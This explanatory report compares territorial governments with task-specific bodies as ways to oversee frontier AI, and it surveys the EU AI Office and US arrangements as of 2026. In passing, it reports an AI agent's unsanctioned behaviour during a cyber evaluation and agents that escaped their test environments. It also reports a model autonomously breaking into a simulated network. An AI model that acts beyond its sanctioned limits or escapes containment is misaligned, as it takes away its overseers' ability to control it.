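# Territorial or task-specific bodies for overseeing frontier AI development

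## What separates a territorial government from a task-specific body?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Overseeing it means setting rules for the companies that build these models, checking that they follow the rules, and acting when they do not. A territorial government, such as a state or the European Union, can add AI to the other matters it handles for everyone within its borders. Alternatively, countries can set up a task-specific body, which deals with a single problem and covers everyone that problem affects, whatever other organisations they belong to. Political scientists developed this distinction in work on city services and European integration.

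The choice arises because a model's makers, testers and users are often in different countries. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published a test of models from OpenAI, an American company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) examined whether a model working alone could find and exploit a route into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the result measures what they can do and gives little idea of what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told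 organisations to reassess their resilience.

An American company, OpenAI, built this model, a British office tested it, and customers worldwide can use the company's products. The United States can give OpenAI orders. The United Kingdom can run tests, but it can hardly test the model with the safeguards off unless the company helps. A third country whose hospitals run networks like Zero Energy bears part of the risk and may be unable to do either. Economists call such an effect on people outside the jurisdiction that makes the decision an externality, or spillover.

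### What there is to oversee

Overseers of a frontier model can intervene at several points, including compute and the model's weights. Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models, and the amount of calculation these perform. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. It later measured narrower gaps, but warned that these did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in cyber ability.

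An overseer gets its evidence from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 frontier systems since the institute's founding in 2023, in fields including cyber security, chemistry and biology. However, AISI's simulated networks have lacked active defenders and alarms, so a model's success there overstates the danger to well-guarded real networks.

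Oversight itself consists of several jobs that need not belong to the same organisation:

- Setting standards, for instance for how securely a company must store its weights.
- Testing models against those standards.
- Licensing, which means deciding who may train or release a model at all.
- Inspecting laboratories and data centres to check what companies report about themselves.
- Enforcing, by fines or by an order to withdraw a model.
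- Handling incidents: collecting reports, finding the cause and warning others. AISI has published one such report on its own work, about an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation.

The jobs involved in overseeing frontier AI differ in how much authority they need. Hooghe, Marks and Schakel, in *Multilevel governance*, define authority as the competence to make binding decisions that people regard as legitimate. Licensing and enforcement require authority in that sense. Testing does not, because a test result binds nobody until someone with authority acts on it. Different jobs may therefore belong to different bodies.

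### Two packages of answers

*Unraveling the Central State, but How?*, by the political scientists Hooghe and Marks (2003), is the standard account of the two designs. They observed that central states were passing authority upward, downward and sideways, and that scholars agreed on little about how it should then be organized. They asked whether a jurisdiction should be built around a particular community or a particular policy problem, whether it should hold many powers or one, whether there should be few jurisdictions or many, and whether they should be permanent or temporary.

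They claim that the answers form two coherent packages, which they label Type I (the territorial government) and Type II (the task-specific body).

| Attribute | Territorial government (Type I) | Task-specific body (Type II) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose: many policy matters together | One task, or a few related ones |
| Membership | Separate: each person has one government at each level | Intersecting: a person may belong to several bodies at once |
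| Levels | A few | No limit |
| Design | One durable, system-wide architecture | Flexible, with a design to suit each problem |

Scope and membership are properties of a single jurisdiction, but the number of levels and the overall design belong to a whole system and can't be determined by examining one organisation. This difference matters for Michael Zürn's later objection to the scheme.

A resident of Chapel Hill lives in one town, which lies in one county (Orange), in one state (North Carolina), in one country. Hooghe and Marks compare these nested territorial governments to a Russian doll. The layers are few and differ greatly in size: the median American state has 3.76 million people, the median county 69,600 and the median unit below the county 8,800. At each layer the same government deals with many subjects, usually through an elected legislature, an executive and courts. The number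 of governments is kept small to make them easier to coordinate.

Switzerland also has nested territorial governments, but its communes set up *Zweckverbände*, associations for a particular purpose, to run services such as hospitals, nursing homes or rubbish collection on a larger scale than one commune could. The canton of Zurich alone had 178 of these associations in 1994. The nearest American equivalent is the special district, a local authority that typically provides one service, such as fire protection, water, libraries or cemeteries. Hooghe and Marks report 12,340 special districts in 1952 and 35,356 in 2002, of which 91 per cent had a single function. The total excludes more than 13,500 independent school districts. The Houston metropolitan area had 665 special districts in 1992. The boundaries of special districts cross one another, so two neighbours may share a fire district but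 have different water suppliers.

Territorial governments and task-specific bodies also assume different things about what holds their members together. People in a territorial government usually belong to a community they identify with, and those who dislike its decisions mostly have to argue and vote, since leaving means moving away. Members of a task-specific body share one need and can often leave. Leaving is harmless in a library district, but much less so when a state could leave an AI body and go on training models that affect everyone else.

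### Why a specialised agency is not a task-specific body

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals only with civil aviation, but it is a specialised agency within a territorial government rather than a task-specific body. It covers the territory of the United States, Congress can widen its powers or abolish it, and it answers to the same president and courts as the rest of the federal government. Creating it did not establish a new jurisdiction with its own members. AISI, as part of a British ministry, belongs in the same category.

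Hooghe and Marks also place government agencies on the territorial side. As evidence of that side's durability, they cite a finding that two-thirds of the American federal agencies of 1923 were still active fifty years later. By contrast, of the 1,063 international governmental organisations that existed in 1981, 723 survived only ten years later. The comparison is rough because international organisations are a mixed group. Hooghe, Marks and Tobias Lenz later classified 32 of the 76 they studied as general-purpose.

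A task-specific body is better identified by whether it has a membership of its own, distinct from that of the government around it, than by whether a state created it. Task-specific bodies generally grow inside territorial systems and under their laws. In the early 1980s, California had 206 statutes that allowed for 55 varieties of special district. Public transport in the San Francisco Bay Area in the late 1970s illustrates the membership test. The city's transit service, Muni, was a division of San Francisco's Public Utilities Commission, so it was a specialised agency of the city government. The Golden Gate Bridge had its own authority, with a 19-member board that six surrounding counties appointed, so it was task-specific. Hooghe and Marks count both among seven overlapping transport jurisdictions, which is less strict than the distinction requires.

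### Borderline cases

International organisations are harder to sort, because states create all of them and few resemble governments. In *A Theory of International Organization*, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) ask whom an organisation governs, how many policies it covers, and how completely its founding contract specifies its purpose. A general-purpose organisation has members with related norms, covers many policies and has an open-ended contract. A task-specific one includes those the problem affects, covers few policies and has a fairly complete contract.

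The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) counts as task-specific because its subject is narrow. The United Nations calls it a "specialized agency", which could mislead, since ICAO is not an office of any government. It has its own treaty and more than 180 member states. But it does not look much like a Swiss hospital association. It has lasted since the 1940s and has nearly the same members as the United Nations, so the idea of intersecting memberships does little to explain its classification.

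The EU is a territorial government even though it spans 27 states. Its treaties set an open-ended aim, "an ever closer union", and Article 352 lets the member governments, acting unanimously and with the European Parliament's consent, take powers the treaties did not provide when they need them to reach a treaty objective. The EU fits the category imperfectly because, as Trein points out in *Multi-level Governance*, it has integrated some policy fields deeply while member states keep control of others. But a European law on AI is still an act of a general-purpose authority.

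Hooghe and colleagues class the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine as task-specific, although its few members all come from one region, because it deals only with shipping on one river and the related social rights and environmental effects. They treat the size of the membership as secondary because it depends on whether the problem is local or global. By the same reasoning, a body for the handful of countries that make advanced chips would be task-specific, even with so few members.

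Whether an industry organisation counts as a task-specific body depends on the definition of governance. Trein's definition of multi-level governance includes private organisations that regulate themselves, but Hooghe and Marks define governance as binding decision making in the public sphere. Under Hooghe and Marks's definition, a group of AI companies that sets voluntary rules is not a task-specific body, though it comes closer if a government makes its rules binding.

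### Are there only two types?

Hooghe and colleagues argue that international organisations fall into two groups because of a trade-off over size. A large membership is efficient because it spreads costs and includes everyone a decision affects, but it also brings together people who share few norms and may see common rule as rule by foreigners. States can therefore keep the group small and cooperate on an open-ended range of subjects, or admit everyone and closely specify one subject. Across 76 organisations, the number of members correlates at −0.85 with an index of shared religion, culture, geography, political regime and legal tradition. The median general-purpose organisation has 10 members and the median task-specific one has 110, with very few organisations of intermediate size. If this is right, states as different as the United States and China could share a body for one AI task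 far more easily than a general-purpose authority.

Zürn (2020), in *Unravelling multi-level governance systems*, accepts that scale and community are in tension but disputes that it is an either/or choice. People can belong to several communities at once with different degrees of attachment. Many Europeans feel both national and European, and there are signs of a thin global community too. Zürn also argues that the types describe whole political systems, while the test counts single organisations. Any established Western democracy contains hundreds of task-specific institutions alongside its general-purpose ones, and a political centre coordinates them. Counting systems instead would leave a small sample of eight to ten regional cases and one global case.

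Zürn therefore treats the kind of community and the relations among institutions as two dimensions, either of which can rise without the other falling. In the table, he represents them as the pattern of identity and the strength of the political centre.

| | Weak political centre | Strong political centre |
|---|---|---|
| **One dominant identity** | Decentralised federalism (Canada) | Centralised federalism (Germany) |
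| **Multiple identities** | Global governance | Supranational integration (the EU, as Brussels conceives it) |

In their 2019 data, Hooghe and colleagues find that general-purpose organisations need a strong community, while task-specific ones exist with either a strong or a weak one. Organisations should therefore fall into only three of the four possible combinations of scope and community. The EU is broad with a strong community, the Rhine commission is narrow with a fairly strong one, and ICAO is narrow with a weak one. Broad organisations with a weak community should not exist. Zürn answers that the United Nations and the G20 summits are examples, though feeble ones, because they have little power to coordinate the specialised organisations around them.

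The two types can still describe single organisations despite the objection, but it raises the question of what institutions surround them. A state can divide AI oversight among a dozen agencies and still have a cabinet, a legislature and courts to settle disputes between them, whereas a dozen international AI bodies would have only the United Nations and the G20.

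## When does each design work better?

### Matching size to task

Hooghe and Marks point out that a large jurisdiction can tax and redistribute more efficiently, as well as spread costs and contain spillovers. But it tends to impose one policy on places that differ. Los Angeles, on low ground surrounded by hills, has a different smog problem from Denver, on a high plateau. People in different regions may also want different things from government, and satisfying them can be worth losing some of the savings from scale.

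The best size for a jurisdiction varies from policy to policy. Unit costs fall most with size for services that spend mainly on equipment and infrastructure, such as defence, and least for those that spend mainly on staff, such as schools. Greenhouse gas emissions affect the whole planet, while spillovers from waste disposal or town planning are local or regional. A single central government would be the right size for only some of these policies.

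### The coordination dilemma

Even when each jurisdiction is a suitable size, its decisions will still affect the others, so they must coordinate or accept results that leave everyone worse off. Hooghe and Marks call this the coordination dilemma. They borrow a rule from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf and call it Scharpf's law. Under this rule, the transaction costs of a negotiated solution rise exponentially with the number of affected parties until they become prohibitive. Transaction costs are the time, money and effort spent on reaching and enforcing a deal.

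Hooghe and Marks explain the law with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by breaking an agreement that the others keep, but all do better if all keep it than if all break it. Two governments that deal with each other year after year can sustain an agreement because each can answer a breach in kind. Among fifty governments, a breach is harder to punish because a government that retaliates by abandoning the agreement also hurts the forty-eight that kept it. Governments then gain by free riding, unless a higher authority can punish it or shared norms lead them to monitor each other.

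A group of *n* jurisdictions contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of *n*. The count grows exponentially only if it includes every possible coalition of two or more members, of which there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1.

| Jurisdictions | Pairs | Possible coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 27 (the EU) | 351 | 134,217,700 |
| 193 (the United Nations) | 18,528 | about 10⁵⁸ |

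Scharpf's law is best read as a worst case. Negotiators avoid examining every coalition by forming blocs, letting a small committee write the draft, or agreeing to vote by majority. The law applies most strongly where every party has a veto and one text must satisfy them all, so the decision rule matters as well as the number of parties.

Hooghe and Marks see two ways to make coordination between jurisdictions easier. Territorial governments limit the number of parties. Ten states dealing with each other directly form 45 pairs. If they join two federations of five, there are 10 pairs inside each federation and one pair between the two, for a total of 21. Task-specific bodies limit how much jurisdictions have to deal with each other, by giving each body a subject that barely overlaps with the others.

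Specialisation saves less bargaining than it seems to. If ten states each handle the same three tasks, with spillovers onto all the others, each of the 45 pairs of states has three subjects to settle, which makes 135 items. If the states instead hand each task to a separate body that all ten join, there are only 3 pairs of bodies, but each body contains 45 pairs of members, so the same 135 items have to be settled inside the bodies.

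When states move a task to a task-specific body, their delegates know the subject, and a permanent body can have a staff and a voting rule. But a state that cares most about that task can no longer offer a concession on another task in exchange for what it wants. Hooghe and Marks count such trades among the advantages of general-purpose government.

Bodies with fewer members need less bargaining. If each task affects only four of the ten states, each body has 6 pairs of states, and adding the links between bodies brings the total to 21, the same as for the two federations. Task-specific bodies therefore reduce bargaining most when each problem affects only a few states. When a problem affects nearly all of them, any reduction has to come from better procedures.

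### Separable tasks

The three bodies can coordinate with little effort only if their tasks are separable. The organisation theorist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the links within its parts are stronger than the links between them. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in aggregate in the long run. A library district and a fire district come close to this. Longer library hours do not slow a fire engine, though over the years both districts draw on the same taxpayers.

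Chisholm (1992) argues in *Coordination Without Hierarchy* that how much the parts of a field depend on each other is a question of fact, to be settled case by case. He draws on Simon's suggestion that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, whereas reformers who see many agencies in one field tend to assume that everything there depends on everything else. An organisation with more internal connections than its surroundings require adapts more slowly than a looser one.

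International experience is less encouraging. States have concluded more than 150 environmental treaties, most of them on a single problem such as whaling or hazardous waste. Hooghe and Marks note that few of these are fully separate from other agreements. The Convention on Biological Diversity, for instance, overlaps with the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property. The same difficulty could arise in AI if one body licensed models based on another body's tests.

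Task-specific bodies may take on other tasks over time. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as irrigation water, observed that their organisations tended to deal with other local problems too. Giving an existing organisation another job may be easier than creating a new organisation.

### Competition, exit and voice

In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described American metropolitan areas as polycentric, meaning that they had many formally independent centres of decision making. A polycentric system can include both territorial governments and task-specific bodies. Defenders of such systems argue that having many centres represents local people better and that competition between the centres improves services.

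The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed "functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions". Each would perform one function over whatever area that function requires, so jurisdictions would overlap. People or whole communes could choose which to join. Each jurisdiction would be a government with elected managers, referendums and the power to tax its members. In *A New Concept of European Federalism*, Frey (2009) suggested that Turkey could immediately join a European free-trade jurisdiction and leave political union and the free movement of labour for later.

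The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to bad service, and the proposal relies on both. Exit means leaving, and voice means complaining, protesting or voting for change. Exit can weaken voice, since people about to leave have little reason to protest. Exit can also strengthen voice, as it did when East Germany had to let its citizens leave through Hungary. Those who stayed took this as a sign of weakness, and the protests grew into a mass movement.

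Critics object that many task-specific jurisdictions would need a great deal of coordination. Frey replies that each would form around a spillover and so contain it, and that people would found a new jurisdiction wherever a major spillover remained. But every new jurisdiction adds another party to the coordination dilemma, so his reply works only if few spillovers remain, which again requires separable tasks.

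Berry (2008) raises a different problem in *Piling On*. Governments that cover the same territory cannot compete with one another for residents. Someone who buys a house gets its school district, fire district and city as a bundle, so competition is only between bundles. Frey's model avoids this where people can change jurisdiction without moving. For example, a Swiss citizen can choose between the Protestant and Catholic church communes and pays tax to the one chosen. Switzerland's associations for hospitals or refuse collection fall short of the model because they cannot levy taxes and their citizens rarely vote in them directly.

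Letting members leave works badly in a body meant to contain spillovers, because the member with the most reason to leave is often the one whose conduct worries the others.

### Who has to take part?

Whether a body can work without full participation depends on how its members' efforts combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished the main ways this can happen, and Scott Barrett applied them to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

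- The level of an additive good is the sum of all contributions. Cuts in greenhouse gases are additive, because a tonne has the same effect wherever it comes from.
- The level of a best-shot good is the largest single contribution. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe, and a second, weaker attempt adds nothing.
- The level of a weakest-link good is the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island on which each landowner builds one stretch of the sea wall, so that the lowest stretch decides whether the island floods. Barrett's main case is the eradication of smallpox, which could have spread again from the last country where it circulated.

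Suppose five countries make efforts of 9, 9, 8, 7 and 2. The additive good is the sum, 35, the best-shot good is the highest effort, 9, and the weakest-link good is the lowest, 2. If a country at 9 raises its effort to 10, the additive good rises to 36 and the best-shot good to 10, but the weakest-link good stays at 2. If the country at 2 raises its effort to 7 instead, the weakest-link good rises to 7 and the best-shot good stays at 9.

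One capable territorial government can supply a best-shot good, which depends on the single best effort, by itself. Other countries need only a way to share the result and perhaps the cost. An additive good depends on the sum of all efforts, so it requires the largest contributors. A weakest-link good depends on the smallest effort, so it requires everyone who could set the minimum, including poor countries that need help and reluctant ones that need pressure. Oversight of frontier AI involves more than one of these kinds of good. Discovering a dangerous capability can be a best-shot good because one competent laboratory can warn every country, while protecting a model's weights is a weakest-link good because thieves will try to copy them from whichever holder guards them least.

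### Public transport around San Francisco

Chisholm's study is the main case for coordination without a central authority. Some 35 organisations provided or regulated public transport in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly all of them public and most of them autonomous. Newspapers and politicians called the system chaotic and wanted the organisations merged. Chisholm observed the officials at work and compared them with those in Washington, D.C., where the system was more consolidated.

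Chisholm argues that Bay Area staff coordinated through personal contacts, unwritten bargains and an expectation that favours would be returned. He thinks such arrangements adapt well to surprises, while central schemes work best when the task is familiar and stable. Mergers had often disappointed, and he describes the US Department of Energy, which absorbed several independent agencies, as little more than a holding company for them. He developed much of the theory while collecting the data, so he drew his conclusions from the two cities more than he tested them there.

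Later accounts of the same region are less favourable. *A Regional Transit Coordinator for the Bay Area* (2020), by the local urban-policy organisation SPUR, listed poor connections, uncoordinated investment, and maps, schedules and fares that differed between operators. SPUR attributed many of these problems directly to the division of transit among more than two dozen operators.

The operators and the regional transport commission have since set up a more formal structure, a joint council of their executives. According to Seamless Bay Area's *Next steps in the evolution of seamless transit*, they have introduced free transfers and an all-agency pass for organisations, and have begun to roll out common signs. Six agencies in the north of the region reorganised their routes to work as one network, and ridership rose by 20 per cent. But consultants who reviewed the arrangement after two years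 found progress slower than projected, and a new payment system was more than two years late, partly because of its contractor. Seamless Bay Area, which campaigns for integration, wants coordination to be mandatory.

Independent bodies in the Bay Area have thus been able to cooperate, but only as fast as the slowest of them agreed. A two-year delay is a nuisance for bus timetables, but it would matter much more when overseeing a technology that changes within months.

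### Spending and turnout in special districts

There are better statistics on American special districts. Berry compared 2,910 counties, using data from 2002, by the number of overlapping bodies with power to tax, such as school and fire districts, per municipality. After allowing for income, population, education and other differences, local governments in counties with four such bodies per municipality together raised between $137 and $402 more revenue per resident than those in counties with one. That is roughly 10 to 25 per cent of the median of $1,486.

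Berry's explanation is that districts tax many of the same people, and each district's officials value the full benefit of their own service but disregard part of the burden on the taxpayers they share. Voters might restrain these officials, but few vote. Berry cites an estimate that turnout of 2 to 5 per cent is not unusual in special-district elections. In California, members of teachers' unions were two to seven times as likely as other registered voters to vote in school-district elections. Low turnout is a wider problem in American local elections, where it is often below 20 per cent according to a University of Chicago primer, but special districts are an extreme case. In his 2009 book *Imperfect Union*, Berry argues that moving a subject from a general-purpose government to a single-function district gives the interest groups concerned more influence over it.

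The causation could run the other way, because places that want to spend more might create more districts. Berry therefore estimated the effect using only the differences in overlap that came from state laws or already existed in 1972, and still found it. Counties with more overlap offered no greater variety of services, and they spent more even on services that nearly every county provides, so the extra districts were not simply adding kinds of service. Berry cites Kathryn Foster's *The Political Economy of Special-Purpose Government* (1997) for further evidence on that point.

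Other findings limit this conclusion. A London School of Economics (LSE) article (2019) reported that overlap raised revenue by up to 10 per cent but the number of local public employees only slightly. *Special districts cover services over large areas, but there is still duplication* (Goodman and Carroll, 2023) used nearly fifty years of data and found that districts covering a large area often replaced county spending, though duplication remained common. Frey cites research finding that autonomous, democratically run special districts were significantly more efficient than dependent ones.

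California allows a more direct test because in 2000 it gave county commissions the power to initiate mergers and dissolutions of special districts. *The Fiscal Consequences of Special District Consolidation* (St.Clair, 2026) compares California with a weighted combination of other states chosen to resemble it before the reform. California ended up with 15 per cent fewer special districts than the comparison predicted, mainly because their growth slowed. Local spending per person did not fall, and the governments that remained spent about 16 per cent more than similar ones elsewhere.

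The reform hardly touched administrative districts, such as insurance and housing-finance authorities, where mergers seemed most likely to save money. Berry may still be right that overlap raises spending, but having fewer bodies did not by itself reduce it. The design of AI oversight should therefore not rest on expected savings from fewer bodies.

The mechanism carries over to AI more easily. International bodies would seldom tax citizens, but several could make demands on the same few companies, each ignoring the time the others already take up. Those companies would also have the strongest reason to attend every meeting.

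### How international organisations have fared

Hooghe and Marks compare the survival of American agencies with that of international organisations, using survival figures for the international organisations from *Inertia and change in the constellation of international governmental organizations, 1981–1992* (Shanks, Jacobson and Kaplan, 1996). In those years, most Eastern bloc organisations disappeared or became inactive, as did many regional ones in developing countries, and about 400 new organisations appeared. Hooghe and Marks treat this turnover as a sign of flexibility, but the collapse of a political alliance is poor evidence that bodies close once their task is done. Existing international organisations created most of the new ones, so the number of bodies to coordinate can grow without governments having planned it.

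In *Patterns of international organization*, Lenz, Bezuijen and colleagues (2014) assembled data on the membership and decision rules of 72 organisations between 1950 and 2010. They argue that general-purpose and task-specific organisations exercise authority in markedly different ways.

A related working paper, *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, covers 40 organisations from 1950 to 2019. Changes in the balance between democracies and autocracies among an organisation's members were correlated with changes in its design, but only in general-purpose organisations. The paper's explanation is that a broad remit gives democracies and autocracies more divergent interests in how the organisation works. This fits the idea that the United States and China could more easily share a narrow body. However, the finding is a correlation, and a narrow remit may not reduce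 tension between rivals if it covers the very thing they are competing over, such as advanced chips.

### A checklist

Some problems need strengths from both designs. A weakest-link good that depends on many countries requires a wide membership, which a task-specific body can attract more easily. It also requires power over reluctant members, which territorial governments have and most international bodies lack.

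| Question | A territorial government works better if | A task-specific body works better if |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the spillovers fall? | Mostly inside its borders | On a group of people that no government covers |
| Are the tasks separable? | A decision on one changes the others | Decisions on one barely affect the others |
| How many parties must agree? | Many, and a shared government can decide for them | Few, or many who accept a voting rule |
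| How do efforts combine? | One capable state is enough, or the weakest link is within its reach | The result depends on efforts in several countries |
| What happens if a member leaves? | Others suffer, so someone must be able to compel | The cost falls mainly on the one who leaves |
| Do the parties need to trade concessions? | Yes, across several subjects | No, each subject offers all of them a gain |
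| What do the members share? | An identity and common norms | One need, and perhaps little else |
| Who will take part? | Only those with most at stake would follow a narrow body | A wide range of affected people will follow it |

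## Who oversees frontier AI today?

As of December 2026, every authority that can give a frontier developer a binding order belongs to a territorial government. The bodies closest to being task-specific advise governments, compare testing methods or publish findings. Territorial governments differ widely in how much power they have taken. The European Union can demand documents from a developer, fine it and take its model off the market. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, but the federal government relies mainly on their promises.

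### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to every company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. OpenAI is therefore subject to EU law for a model it trained in the United States if it offers the model in the EU. The EU can address some spillovers that start outside its borders by controlling access to its market.

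The AI Office supervises these models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD. It is part of a Commission department and has no members of its own, so it is a specialised agency of a territorial government, like the FAA. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three that escalate:

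1. Under Article 91 the Office can demand information, such as technical documents and summaries of training data.
2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93 it can require the company to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

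The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company before evaluating a model or requiring measures. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas 27 national authorities enforce the EU's data-protection law, and critics have found some of them short of resources and inconsistent.

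The EU AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" before making formal demands, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Commission, which can punish companies, warns in its guidelines that those outside the code should expect more requests for information.

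Staffing may limit the Office more than the law does. The Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security, according to a parliamentary reply quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

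Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cited an initial budget of £100 million for the UK's AISI, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people had moved from the Office to AISI within a year. These figures predate the Office's enforcement powers, but they suggest that the EU gave its regulator a smaller technical budget than Britain gave an institute that has no power to issue fines.

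Without technical staff, the Office has to trust much of what companies tell it. In an open letter (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), several civil-society groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

### National authorities in the EU

The AI Office oversees models, while national market surveillance authorities oversee most AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product that uses one, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants.

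The Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries for 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). States may choose how to organise the work. Cyprus gave the main roles to a single commissioner, while Finland divided them among existing authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

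Ireland named fifteen authorities, covering fields such as media, transport, healthcare and financial services. *Ready, Set, Regulate* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explained that Ireland planned a national AI Office to keep them consistent. The government appointed the office's chairwoman and board in August 2026. The authorities face a small version of the coordination dilemma, but they all answer to one state that can settle their disputes.

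In July 2026 an EU amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave the AI Office exclusive authority over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It also gave the office exclusive authority over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore oversees OpenAI's own chatbot, while national authorities still oversee a recruitment tool that another firm builds on an OpenAI model. Because a developer's model and its own product are hard to judge separately, the change spares the developer from having one overseer for the model and up to 27 others for the product.

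The exceptions are in the areas that states guard most closely. National authorities keep oversight of AI systems for law enforcement, border management, the administration of justice and certain financial institutions, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Much of their work has not begun, because the Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

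Three further bodies connect the levels. Member states sit on the AI Board, which in November 2026 endorsed rules giving it a chair elected for two years. An Advisory Forum brings in companies and civil society. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Its warnings can prompt the AI Office to evaluate a model.

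### What Washington can ask for

The US federal government's specialist testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Trump administration renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute and shifted its emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). An executive order calls for developers to submit new models for review, but they can decline.

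On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that outside auditors and evaluators would follow internal risk reviews, and that boards would independently review the auditors' reports.

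Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, and no European company received an invitation, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The one-page accord carries no penalties. It originally had no timetable either, but the six companies agreed to one in early December, which Stan (2026) set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

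- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that missed every date would face no legal penalty under the accord, but it would break a public promise to the president, which may matter a good deal to firms that want federal contracts and permits. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

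The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, negotiated these dates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It had no statutory authority or budget when Trump named its leaders in October. Later that month it began work on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

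The Force is a coordinating committee inside a territorial government, and its members keep the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's FTC, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments. The investigation also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates models. Ferguson, a vice-chair of the Force, can therefore ask a company to cooperate with the Force and also demand its documents as head of the FTC. A company might reasonably be more guarded with the Force as a result.

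Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six cases of AI governance, from sentencing software to laboratories' own pledges. Rost called voluntary commitments "the actually operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems". That judgement still fits American federal policy, but the EU's new powers weaken it for models sold in Europe. Rost also found that institutional design was weakest for frontier AI. With six cases and one analyst, the comparison cannot show whether advanced models are harder to govern or governments have not built stronger institutions for them.

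### California, New York and federal pre-emption

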